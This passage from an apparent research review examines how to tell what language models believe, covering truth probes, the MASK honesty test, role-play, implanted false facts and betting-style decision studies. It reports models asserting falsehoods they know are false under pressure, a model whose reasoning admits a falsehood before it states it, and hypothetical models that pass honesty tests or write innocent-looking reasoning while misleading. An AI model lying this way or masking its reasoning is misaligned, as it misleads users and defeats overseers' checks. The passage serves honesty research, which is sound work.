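Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. The model's choices are harder to predict when its aims are unknown, because accurate beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

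No standard is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate until they were tested on negated statements, and a CCS probe can be coherent just by detecting the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers. A model that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would in some sense have beliefs, but no single probe could read them.

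Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy and met the standard of use, since shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Truth directions were consistent across subjects when the researchers trained the probes on varied data. Probes on single attention heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

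This is better evidence of belief than accuracy alone, and the result on use answers part of the objection about the uncle. That result leaves the worry about plausibility open, because making a claim more plausible to a model would also change the model's behavior. The moderate coherence is also a problem, because a representation that classifies a claim and its rewording differently does not identify one belief. Friedman and Duede (2026) go further, arguing in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to settle whether a model has beliefs without evidence from behavior.

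Two studies show why researchers need to test separately whether a model uses the information a probe detects. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected when a model was reasoning from corrupted steps, but the model didn't use that information when it reported its confidence, which reflected only whether the final answer looked plausible. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a representation that models do use. Models took back a wrong answer only when their activations had represented it as incorrect while they were writing it, and changing those activations changed whether they retracted. Readings of the activations often differed from the models' answers to separate factual questions, so they predicted retractions that the answers alone would not have.

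### Adding a probe to the two questions

Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether people use only 10% of their brains, and "Yes" again when asked whether it believes this. A probe could in principle show whether the model is sincerely mistaken or lying. If the probe also classifies the claim as true, the model is more likely to be sincerely mistaken, but a probe that tracks common opinion would classify the claim as true too.

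If the probe classifies the claim as false, the model may be insincere, but this is less likely than it may seem. For example, if a probe matches a model's beliefs on 95% of claims and the model is insincere in 10 of 1,000 answers, the probe should disagree with nine or ten of the insincere answers and about 50 of the 990 sincere ones. Only about one in six disagreements would then involve insincerity, even with a probe much better than most described here.

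A researcher can test whether a disagreement is real by rewording and negating the claim, and by checking whether moving the cutoff on the model's own probabilities would remove the disagreement. A probe output near 0.5 suggests that the model has no firm view to conceal. There would be much stronger evidence that the model believes one thing and says another if the probe's output were confident and passed these checks, and if shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction also changed the model's choices.

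Suppose the model says that a claim is false but that it believes the claim. The probe will probably classify the claim as false, but it isn't a neutral test of the two answers. It was trained on labels for whether claims are true, so we should expect it to agree with the model's answer to that question. The probe can confirm that the model's activations distinguish this claim from true ones, but it can't show why the model said it believed the claim, or whether that self-report was mistaken or insincere.

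The probe would be more informative if researchers applied it while the model processed each question. If it classified the claim the same way both times, the conflict would probably arise when the model turns a shared judgment into an answer. If the classification changed, the mention of belief would have altered whatever the probe measures. A change of format can also shift all of a probe's outputs up or down, so the comparison needs care. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found such a shift between plain text and chat, although the truth direction did not change. It therefore reports the gap between the probe's outputs for different claims instead of the raw values.

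A probe trained directly on the self-directed question would need labels for what a model believes. Researchers could get these labels from the model's behavior, or from training meant to give it a known belief. *Did you lie?* (2026) lists both, along with internal evidence, as ways to verify beliefs, but treats none of the three as sufficient alone.

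## Answers given under pressure, in a role or after training on falsehoods

Asking a model "Is X true?" shows what it believes only if nothing else determines the answer. But a company's instructions may call for a false answer, the model may be playing a character who would give one, or training may have taught it a falsehood. Starting a new conversation removes the instructions and the character but not the effects of training. In several experiments, researchers created these conditions deliberately. They knew which falsehood to expect, so they could test whether the model believed it or only said it.

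### How MASK identifies a belief

MASK, the honesty test from Ren and colleagues, compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when nothing pushes it to lie. They define a belief as the model's answer to neutral factual questions, provided that its answers to related questions fit with it. Each of the 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a part left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The procedure has five steps:

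1. The researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as making a press statement more favorable. They record what the model says.
2. They ask about the proposition three times without the pressure.
3. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details.
4. Another language model, acting as a judge, decides which version of the proposition each reply supports. A reply such as "some people say" supports none.
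5. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers.

The verdict is "no belief" if the neutral answers conflict or the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Asking only once cannot detect such cases. If a model has no view on a claim and answers "Yes" or "No" at random, each half the time, a single answer will always look like a belief. Three answers will agree a quarter of the time, and five only one time in 16. Repeating the question helps less if the model habitually gives the same answer. If it says "Yes" 90% of the time whatever the claim, three answers will agree 73% of the time. Questions about related details can expose this habit if someone who consistently believed the claim would have to answer "No" to some of them.

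The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand to check the automated judge. Their verdicts on lying matched the judge's 86.4% of the time. Errors at this rate don't matter much when comparing a model that lies on 27% of examples with one that lies on 63%, but they would matter more for recent models that lie on fewer than 10%, unless the judge has also improved.

The researchers also compared the automated verdicts with GPT-4o's own reports of lying. After its replies to the pressure prompts, they asked a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role, and counted "No" as an admission of lying. With evasive replies excluded, these reports matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the test detects real lying. But GPT-4o could answer the follow-up by checking whether its earlier statement was true, without any record of an intention to deceive.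 Its report of lying may therefore have been another answer about the world, so it is not fully independent of the neutral questions.

### MASK scores in 2025 and 2026

The first scores, from March 2025, are now outdated. Among ten well-known models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%.

The honesty score is 1 minus this share, so evasive replies and missing beliefs also count towards it. A model that dodged every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, although no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Ren and colleagues defend this way of counting for outright false statements, but acknowledge that it records lies of omission as evasion.

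More recent models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that this model was less honest under pressure than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

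Mythos 5.1 asserted falsehoods more readily when the system prompt steered it toward them, including that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. It wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, then asserted it anyway, partly because it considered the reply "low-harm". This reasoning is better evidence of the model's view than a neutral answer from another conversation, because the model wrote it while producing the false statement.

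Some of these replies may be open role-play rather than lies. Ren and colleagues tried to leave out obvious role-play, but developers disagree about how to score what remains. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports lies on 27% of examples in a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses another version, which does not count a reply as a lie when the model is obviously and knowingly role-playing. It reports rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The models also differ, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from the new scoring rule.

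Someone who only wants to know what the model believes need not settle this dispute, because neither a lie nor a performance expresses the model's view.

The scores are also not estimates of how often models lie to ordinary users. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped to build MASK, contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against a list of models that included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts pressed directly for the falsehood, but about half of the disinformation prompts did.

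### A model that misleads consistently

A serious objection to MASK's definition of belief is that if a model gives the same false answer to neutral questions and under pressure, MASK will treat that answer as the model's belief, even if other evidence would show that the model knows the answer is false. The table shows how MASK would classify four models' answers about a false claim.

| The model's actual view | Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result in MASK |
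|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | "No" | "Yes" | Lie |
| The claim is false | "Yes" | "Yes" | Honest but inaccurate |
| The claim is false | "Yes" | "No" | Lie |
| None | Mixed | "Yes" | No belief |

The model in the second row misleads every time but passes the honesty test. Its accuracy score would drop, so a developer might conclude that the model needed better information. In the third row, the test labels the model's only truthful statement a lie.

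To pass in this way on yes-or-no propositions, a model would also have to give answers to the two indirect questions that fit the falsehood. A system prompt telling it to state the falsehood would not be enough, because the neutral questions are asked without that prompt. But training could produce such a model if a developer rewarded answers that fit the falsehood in every setting.

Written reasoning might give the model away, as it did with Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it has tested at controlling the content of their reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning would not be conclusive.

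MASK gives good reason to ask models without pressure and more than once. It can't show that answers given without pressure are sincere, because it uses them as the standard for judging the other answers.

### Speaking as Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing anything about DNA. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested whether such a role changes only what the model says. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, played ten historical figures and five generic people from particular eras. For each character, the researchers used two kinds of false claims about the same topics.

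- *Era-believed* claims are false, but the character would probably have accepted them. One of Darwin's is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves."
- *Era-false* claims are false, and the character would probably have rejected them too. An invented example for Darwin is "Light waves travel only through water."

If playing a role just made the model more tolerant of falsehoods, it would treat false claims as more credible whether or not people in the character's era believed them. If the model adopted the character's beliefs, it should do this only for claims people believed in that era.

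To give a model a role, the researchers described the character in a prompt, put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life into the conversation, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. A more thorough method, *character training*, starts from a short document about the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, then to describe itself as the character.

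For comparison, they trained other models on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The resulting Llama model gave such answers to 6% of open-ended questions.

The researchers looked for changes in belief with a truth probe and two tests of behavior. They rescaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. In one behavioral test, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

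| Training | Change in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When only prompted, the model identified as the character every time, but the probe's measurements changed little. The model also defended the character's false beliefs less often than it did after fine-tuning.

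The probe score in the last row is not directly comparable with the other results, because it is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the behavioral results cover 13 categories of false claims. The larger effect in the misaligned model was not simply due to more training, since that model still changed more on all three measures than a character model given the same amount of training.

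Era-believed claims had an average probe score of 0.43 after fine-tuning, so their average before it must have been about 0.38. That was already much higher than the score of an average falsehood, before the model had learned any role, probably because these claims are plausible. The change in score is therefore more informative than the score itself.

The role still had a specific effect, as fine-tuned Llama defended 14% of era-believed claims but only 0.5% of era-false ones. The probe also scored era-believed claims higher than era-false ones for all 15 characters, under both prompting and fine-tuning, though the era-believed claims were still closer to the false end of the scale than true statements were. The model was more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores when challenged, defending about 7% of those one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation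 above.

Character training went further, making Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Truths that the character's era rejected also got lower credibility scores from a probe trained on the new model, but results from the original model's probe did not confirm this. The training had substantially changed the truth direction, so the original probe was no longer reliable. The researchers conclude that character training partly turns a role into a worldview, and that this is clearer in the larger model.

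A model playing a role can therefore answer a question about the real world with a confident falsehood that it neither defends nor uses much in its reasoning. Challenging the answer once helps show whether it is true. Fine-tuned Llama defended 65% of true claims that the character would also have accepted, compared with 14% of the character's false beliefs. A retraction is weaker evidence that a claim is false, since the model also abandoned about a third of the true ones. It often did so while still speaking as the character, so a retraction doesn't mean that it has dropped the role.

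Removing the role before asking would seem safer, but the experiment doesn't show how well this works after training, because the researchers left the character's prompt in place when they tested the fine-tuned and character-trained models. In the model with emergent misalignment, the probe scores for neutral and positive control topics hardly moved, so a tester who asked it a few neutral questions could easily miss the change.

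### Implanting a false fact

Historical characters have beliefs that the model knows are outdated. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers instead tried to replace part of what a model knows by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They then tested how deeply the model believed each one.

The falsehoods ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events that the model's training data did not cover, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted its training data about earlier events, or were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The researchers called the most obvious falsehoods *egregious*, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

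They used three methods:

- *Prompting*: they had another model write 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, then used the most effective one.
- *Mechanistic editing*: they changed selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.
- *Synthetic document training*: they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world where the claim is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

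*Belief depth* is the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts.

The first is generality, meaning that the model uses the fact even where nobody mentions it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for the extra heat when it describes a commercial bakery's safety rules or estimates its equipment repair budget. Prompting and document training passed these tests for most facts, while mechanistic editing usually failed. Editing could change one statement or consequence without making related answers coherent.

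Robustness means that the belief survives scrutiny. In the tests, the model looked for errors in a text that contained the false fact, and a second model argued against it for four turns. Models often gave up beliefs that came from prompting or mechanistic editing but mostly kept those from document training, and some of the document-trained models tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, asking for up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning made almost no difference. The model sometimes noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes and still chose 450°F.

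One robustness test comes close to asking a model what it believes. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This reduced the rate of false answers only slightly in models trained on documents containing the falsehood, but substantially in models given the falsehood in a prompt. The instruction also told the model to use common sense and first principles, so the mention of belief may not have caused the drop. Still, the result suggests that a document-trained model asked for its real belief will usually repeat the implanted falsehood.

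The third part is how closely the model's internal representations of the implanted claims resemble those of real knowledge. On standard truth probes, prompting had much the same effect as document training. Both made the implanted claims look true and the original facts look false, except for the most egregious claims. The prompting result is surprising because prompting a model to play Darwin barely changed its probe scores. But the Darwin prompt described a person, while these prompts argued for a particular fact. The probes also differed, since these compared rival answers to multiple-choice questions.

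A stricter test separated most implanted facts from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics to distinguish true statements from false ones, then tested them on the remaining topic. The probes could not identify the most plausible falsehoods implanted by training on documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. They identified most of the others.

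A probe could have picked up a difference in the activations that came from the wording of the generated documents rather than from disbelief, since they contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The researchers included implanted true facts partly to guard against such explanations, but they still consider this one possible.

The egregious facts are the clearest example of why one neutral question is not enough. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Either response alone would suggest a settled belief, but together they look more like a conflict in which the model's answer depends on how the task is worded, much as MASK's "no belief" category would suggest.

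For plausible facts, a neutral question works better. After document training, the false answer was usually a good guide to what the model said and did elsewhere. The answer was sincere but wrong, and more neutral questions would not reveal the original fact as a hidden belief. After prompting, the model could give the same false answer to a neutral question but would drop the belief if someone argued against it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to challenge the answer and give the model tasks in which the fact matters. Even then, the scores overstate how clear the model's behavior is, because the researchers left out replies that did not clearly favor either version of a fact.

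### Learning a belief from the reactions it causes

A model can also acquire something like a belief from training text that never states it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with beliefs about the self. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events.

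The researchers trained ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They prepared about 343 reactions for each of six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. They trained each version of a model on the reactions for only one belief. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

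They then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. They scored each reply by the average log-probability of its tokens and counted the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. The main results cover five kinds of question that were not in the training, such as how the model copes and why it thinks something happened.

Before training, models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected with six options. Afterward, they chose the reply that matched their training 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect. Even among replies with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief, the models chose the one that matched their training 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% if they had no preference, so a general shift toward gloomy or cheerful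 replies cannot explain the increase.

Models trained to see themselves as incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than models trained to see themselves as capable, by 7 to 16 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues removed that option, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. When the option was available, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" version on questions that both could answer.

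It is less certain that the models acquired beliefs in a full sense. In one model, the researchers subtracted each reply's score in a neutral context to remove any general preference for its wording. The shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favored the trained belief in particular. The model had apparently come to prefer certain replies in any context. The "I don't know" answers suggest that more than wording changed, because the training contained no factual questions. But Wu and colleagues did not test whether contrary evidence would make the models give up their beliefs, so their results cover only part of belief depth.

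The models' direct self-ratings were less informative than their choices. Training made their ratings on established self-report scales more positive or more negative, but the ratings did not distinguish between beliefs about worth, relationships and competence. A researcher who relied on them could learn that a model had a negative self-image, but not which of these beliefs was negative.

The models learned their reactions in the role of an "ordinary person" talking with a counselor. With no system prompt, or one that described a helpful assistant, the shift in their choices was still 44% to 88% of its original size. A developer who trains a companion chatbot to sound insecure could therefore change its answers even when it appears in another role. The researchers also reproduced the changes in behavior without any training, by putting the belief in the prompt, in 14 of 16 combinations of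 model and task.

Neutral factual questions can therefore mislead researchers about a model like this, even though nobody is pressing it to lie and it has learned nothing false about the subject. If the question allows "I don't know", the answer may reflect how the model has learned to talk about itself. MASK would count an "I don't know" to its neutral questions as "no belief". A researcher can ask again without that option, but then a model with no view must guess. Asking both ways, and repeating the forced question in different words, helps to distinguish a reluctant model from an ignorant one, because a reluctant model should keep giving the same answer once it has to choose.

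## Beliefs inferred from decisions

A model's choices depend on what it takes to be true but don't require it to say so, so researchers can use them to check both what it says about the world and what it says it believes. The choices may support one of these answers over the other if the two conflict, or be evidence against both even if they agree.

A choice depends on what the chooser wants as well as what it believes. A model that advises a user not to pay for a course on unlocking the other 90% of the brain might do so only because the course is expensive. Researchers who use decisions to check a model's answers therefore have to separate its beliefs from its preferences.

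### A refused bet

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The expected gain is

0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.80.

The bet breaks even at a probability of one-third, so an agent that only wants points should refuse it only if it thinks the event is less likely than that. The refusal seems to show that the model doesn't hold the belief it stated.

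There are other explanations, though. Smolin and Wilder note in a similar case that risk aversion could justify different behavior in bets. If a loss matters four times as much to the model as an equal gain, the bet is worth 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 4 = −0.40, and the model should refuse. Post-training may also have made it reluctant to recommend gambling. The generous odds could be a warning that whoever offers them may have information the model lacks. The model may also have reached a different probability when it considered the bet, or made a mistake in working out what to do. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can be fully consistent and still disagree with an answer key if its beliefs and values differ from those behind the key.

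Preferences cannot explain every conflict. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, a 55% probability that someone other than a Democrat would win. If it treated these probabilities as fair prices for two tickets, each paying $1 if its outcome occurred, it would pay $1.05 for both and lose $0.05 whoever won. No attitude to risk makes the two probabilities coherent, although a gap this small could be random variation between conversations.

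### One hidden number for sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder allow for unusual preferences by learning how a model usually decides before they predict its decisions. Each of their three subjects has an unknown with two possible values:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf, where players try to identify hidden enemies, is a werewolf
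- whether people in one condition of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in the other.

The model received 16 requests about each of the 500 cases per subject. Three were for the likelihood of the event, given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. One of these gave no further guidance, and the other 12 came in four matched sets of three. In one set, the model was offered a bet that wins 2 or loses 1, told to screen if the probability was at least 33.3%, or told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent that only compares expected gains and losses would make the same choice in all three versions. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

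The researchers then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. The formula for a decision is

logit(probability of acting) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)).

Here α is the model's general inclination to act, and β, which must be positive, is how sharply its choice depends on z. The researchers estimate both separately for each kind of decision, so a model can be cautious about bets but quick to recommend screening. The table shows two invented models, each as likely to accept the bet as to refuse it when z is one-third.

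| Hidden belief z | Accepts the bet if β = 2 and α = 1.39 | Accepts the bet if β = 10 and α = 6.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 90% | almost 100% |

The model in the last column acts almost as if it applied a fixed threshold. In the experiment, more capable models came closer to this pattern, while weaker ones had flatter and noisier curves.

The formula for the numerical probability assumes that the model's reports vary around an average of z, which puts z on the scale of a probability. The formulas also assume that the 16 responses are independent once z is known, so z has to account for any correlation between them.

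To test this, the researchers estimated α, β and the other fixed values from one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood responses alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood responses. If a model's responses had no common basis, these predictions would fail.

They tested nine models, including Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were generally more accurate for more capable models. For the decisions they studied, using two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or more flexible curves, hardly improved the predictions.

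In a harder test, the researchers left out a whole type of decision or a whole subject. For example, they might estimate the fixed values without any bets and then predict bets, or estimate them from Werewolf and social science and then predict decisions about kidney disease. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. This is the study's best evidence that z is more than a convenient summary of familiar responses.

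### How much one plain request reveals

Asking a capable model for a single probability reveals what it believes nearly as well as inferring z from many responses. For the best models, the answer to one request, such as "Estimate the probability that this patient has chronic kidney disease", recovered over 90% of the full inferred belief's predictive performance, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if the full belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the single probability ranked 87%, the share would be (0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or about 93%.

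The request is about the patient, not the model or its beliefs, yet the answer predicts what the model will choose when it hasn't been shown that answer. Asking a capable model this kind of question about the world is therefore a good way to learn what it believes. With weaker models, the single probability captured less of the inferred belief, and the inferred belief predicted their choices less well.

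Good ranking doesn't show that the numbers can be taken literally, so Smolin and Wilder also checked the value of z at which each model switched from refusing to acting. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, like the model that states 60% and refuses. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. But none of the decisions had real consequences, so a model might behave differently if it could actually order the test or lose the money.

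The belief also depends partly on the reasoning before the answer. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times without giving a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A probability from one conversation can therefore predict a choice in another poorly, even if the model acts on its current view in both.

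### Whether a near-rational agent could hold the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) examines whether a model's choices could have come from a near-rational agent that believed the probabilities the model stated. Such an agent tends to choose options with higher expected value, though its choices may be partly random. The researchers derived two requirements that any such agent must meet, without assuming how bad the agent considers each mistake.

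The first requirement is that the stated probability include all the information about the outcome that affects the model's choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses heart disease in 30 patients, of whom 18 have it, and clears the other 70, of whom 12 have it. The rate of heart disease is 60% among the patients it diagnosed and 17% among those it cleared, so its choices reflect information that the stated 30% leaves out.

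The other requirement is that, as the probability of illness rises, the model should shift toward options that are better when the patient is ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice added information about the true diagnosis beyond its stated probability, but usually only a little. Using the choice along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. Choices clearly followed the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly failed to follow it only in Llama's decisions about fever.

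General caution cannot explain the failures, because the test allows any fixed penalties for errors, but penalties that vary between patients could explain them. For example, a model might fail the test if it was more cautious about older patients and its probabilities also understated the effect of age.

A model can also fail the test without having a second, hidden belief. If it has one belief about each patient, and each response reflects that belief with some random error, then a decision is a second reading of the same belief, and two readings contain more information than one. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they applied a similar test to z, which they inferred from all 16 responses, the most capable models came close to passing. However, this test was easier to pass because the decisions had helped to determine z.

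A model that passed both tests could still be insincere. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its belief and make choices that fit the false report.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven now-outdated models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured confidence from token probabilities, stated confidence or repeated answers.

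The first experiment used a coin toss to check that the models understood betting. Each model had $100 to bet in a market that gave heads a probability of 0.25 or 0.75. Since a fair coin lands heads half the time, the best bet is on heads at 0.25 and on tails at 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount.

The models did much worse when they forecast real events from the prediction site Metaculus. No model bet on the side its own confidence favored more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. The bets were not random, because models usually chose the same side whether the researchers told them to maximize their expected money or a more cautious measure of gain.

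One possible cause is that the models bet on the likelier outcome regardless of price. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and the market price is 0.75, it should bet against the event, because a "Yes" ticket costs more than it is worth. A model that backed the likelier outcome would bet on it instead. The coin toss could not reveal this mistake, since heads and tails are equally likely.

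The market price may also have changed the models' beliefs, because it appeared in the betting prompt but not in the prompt that asked for their confidence. If a model's probability was 0.60 and the market price was 0.20, lowering its probability to 0.20 would leave it no reason to favor either side. But if it lowered its probability only to 0.40, "Yes" would still be the better bet. Learning from the price can therefore explain small or arbitrary bets, but not large bets on the wrong side.

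In another experiment, models could answer a trivia question themselves or use a search tool that they were told was reliable. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was far from perfect and in some cases absent. When a user said an answer was wrong, models were only moderately more likely to defend it if they were confident about it. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent overall.

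Pal and colleagues accept that their measures of confidence may be partly at fault, and that models may have no fixed confidence that guides all their actions.

### Why the conclusions differ

The studies define consistency differently. Suppose a model accepts a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 only when it gives the event at least a 70% chance. Smolin and Wilder's method would learn this threshold from other cases and predict the refusals correctly. Pal and colleagues' main betting test assumes the model maximizes its expected points, so it would count every refusal between 33% and 70% as a mismatch.

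Telling a model what to maximize does not remove this problem, because the model may not fully adopt the goal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, told models how serious different medical mistakes were. The models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by less or more than the specified seriousness called for, and sometimes they shifted the wrong way.

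Reasoning before answering also affects how well a model's decisions fit the probabilities it states. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases from which they could work out both the correct probability and the best decision. GPT-5.5's decisions fit the probability it had stated in a separate conversation 98.4% of the time with medium reasoning and 87.0% without reasoning. When the researchers gave the model the probability and asked only for a decision, its decisions fit that probability 100% of the time with reasoning and 87.7% without. Much of the mismatch without reasoning therefore seems to come from difficulty in turning a probability into a decision, so it is weak evidence about whether the model believes the probability.

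The high agreement with reasoning may also occur because a model can calculate the same number from the table twice. Its view could vary more when forecasting an election or diagnosing a patient. Good decisions also don't guarantee accurate stated beliefs. When Sun and colleagues trained small models only to make better decisions, the decisions improved more than the stated probabilities, perhaps because the models had learned to go straight from the evidence to the action.

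Differences in model capability probably explain another part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder found the least coherence in weaker models, and their study included newer models than Pal and colleagues' did. But in Pal and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The two studies have no models in common, so their results cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

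The results of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* fall between the two and are compatible with both. A probability can predict most of a model's choices and still leave out some information that affects them. For recent, capable models that reason before answering, the evidence favors treating a stated probability as a good but imperfect measure of belief, and some actions may not follow from it.

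### Naming what drove a choice

A model may be able to say how likely an outcome is without being able to say why it chose one option over another. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026) tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices between two drugs, policies or software systems. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four, so each choice involved a trade-off. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

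The researchers estimated the weight of each attribute from a model's choices on 400 problems, using

logit(probability of choosing A) = β₀ + Σ β × d.

Here d is how many levels better A is than B on an attribute, β is that attribute's weight, and β₀ is any general preference for the option labeled A. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety 1.0. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 in favor of A and safety 2.0 in favor of B. With no other differences, the formula predicts B, mainly because of safety, even though efficacy has more weight per level. A model that named efficacy as its main reason might be correctly reporting the attribute it usually weights most but misreporting what decided this choice.

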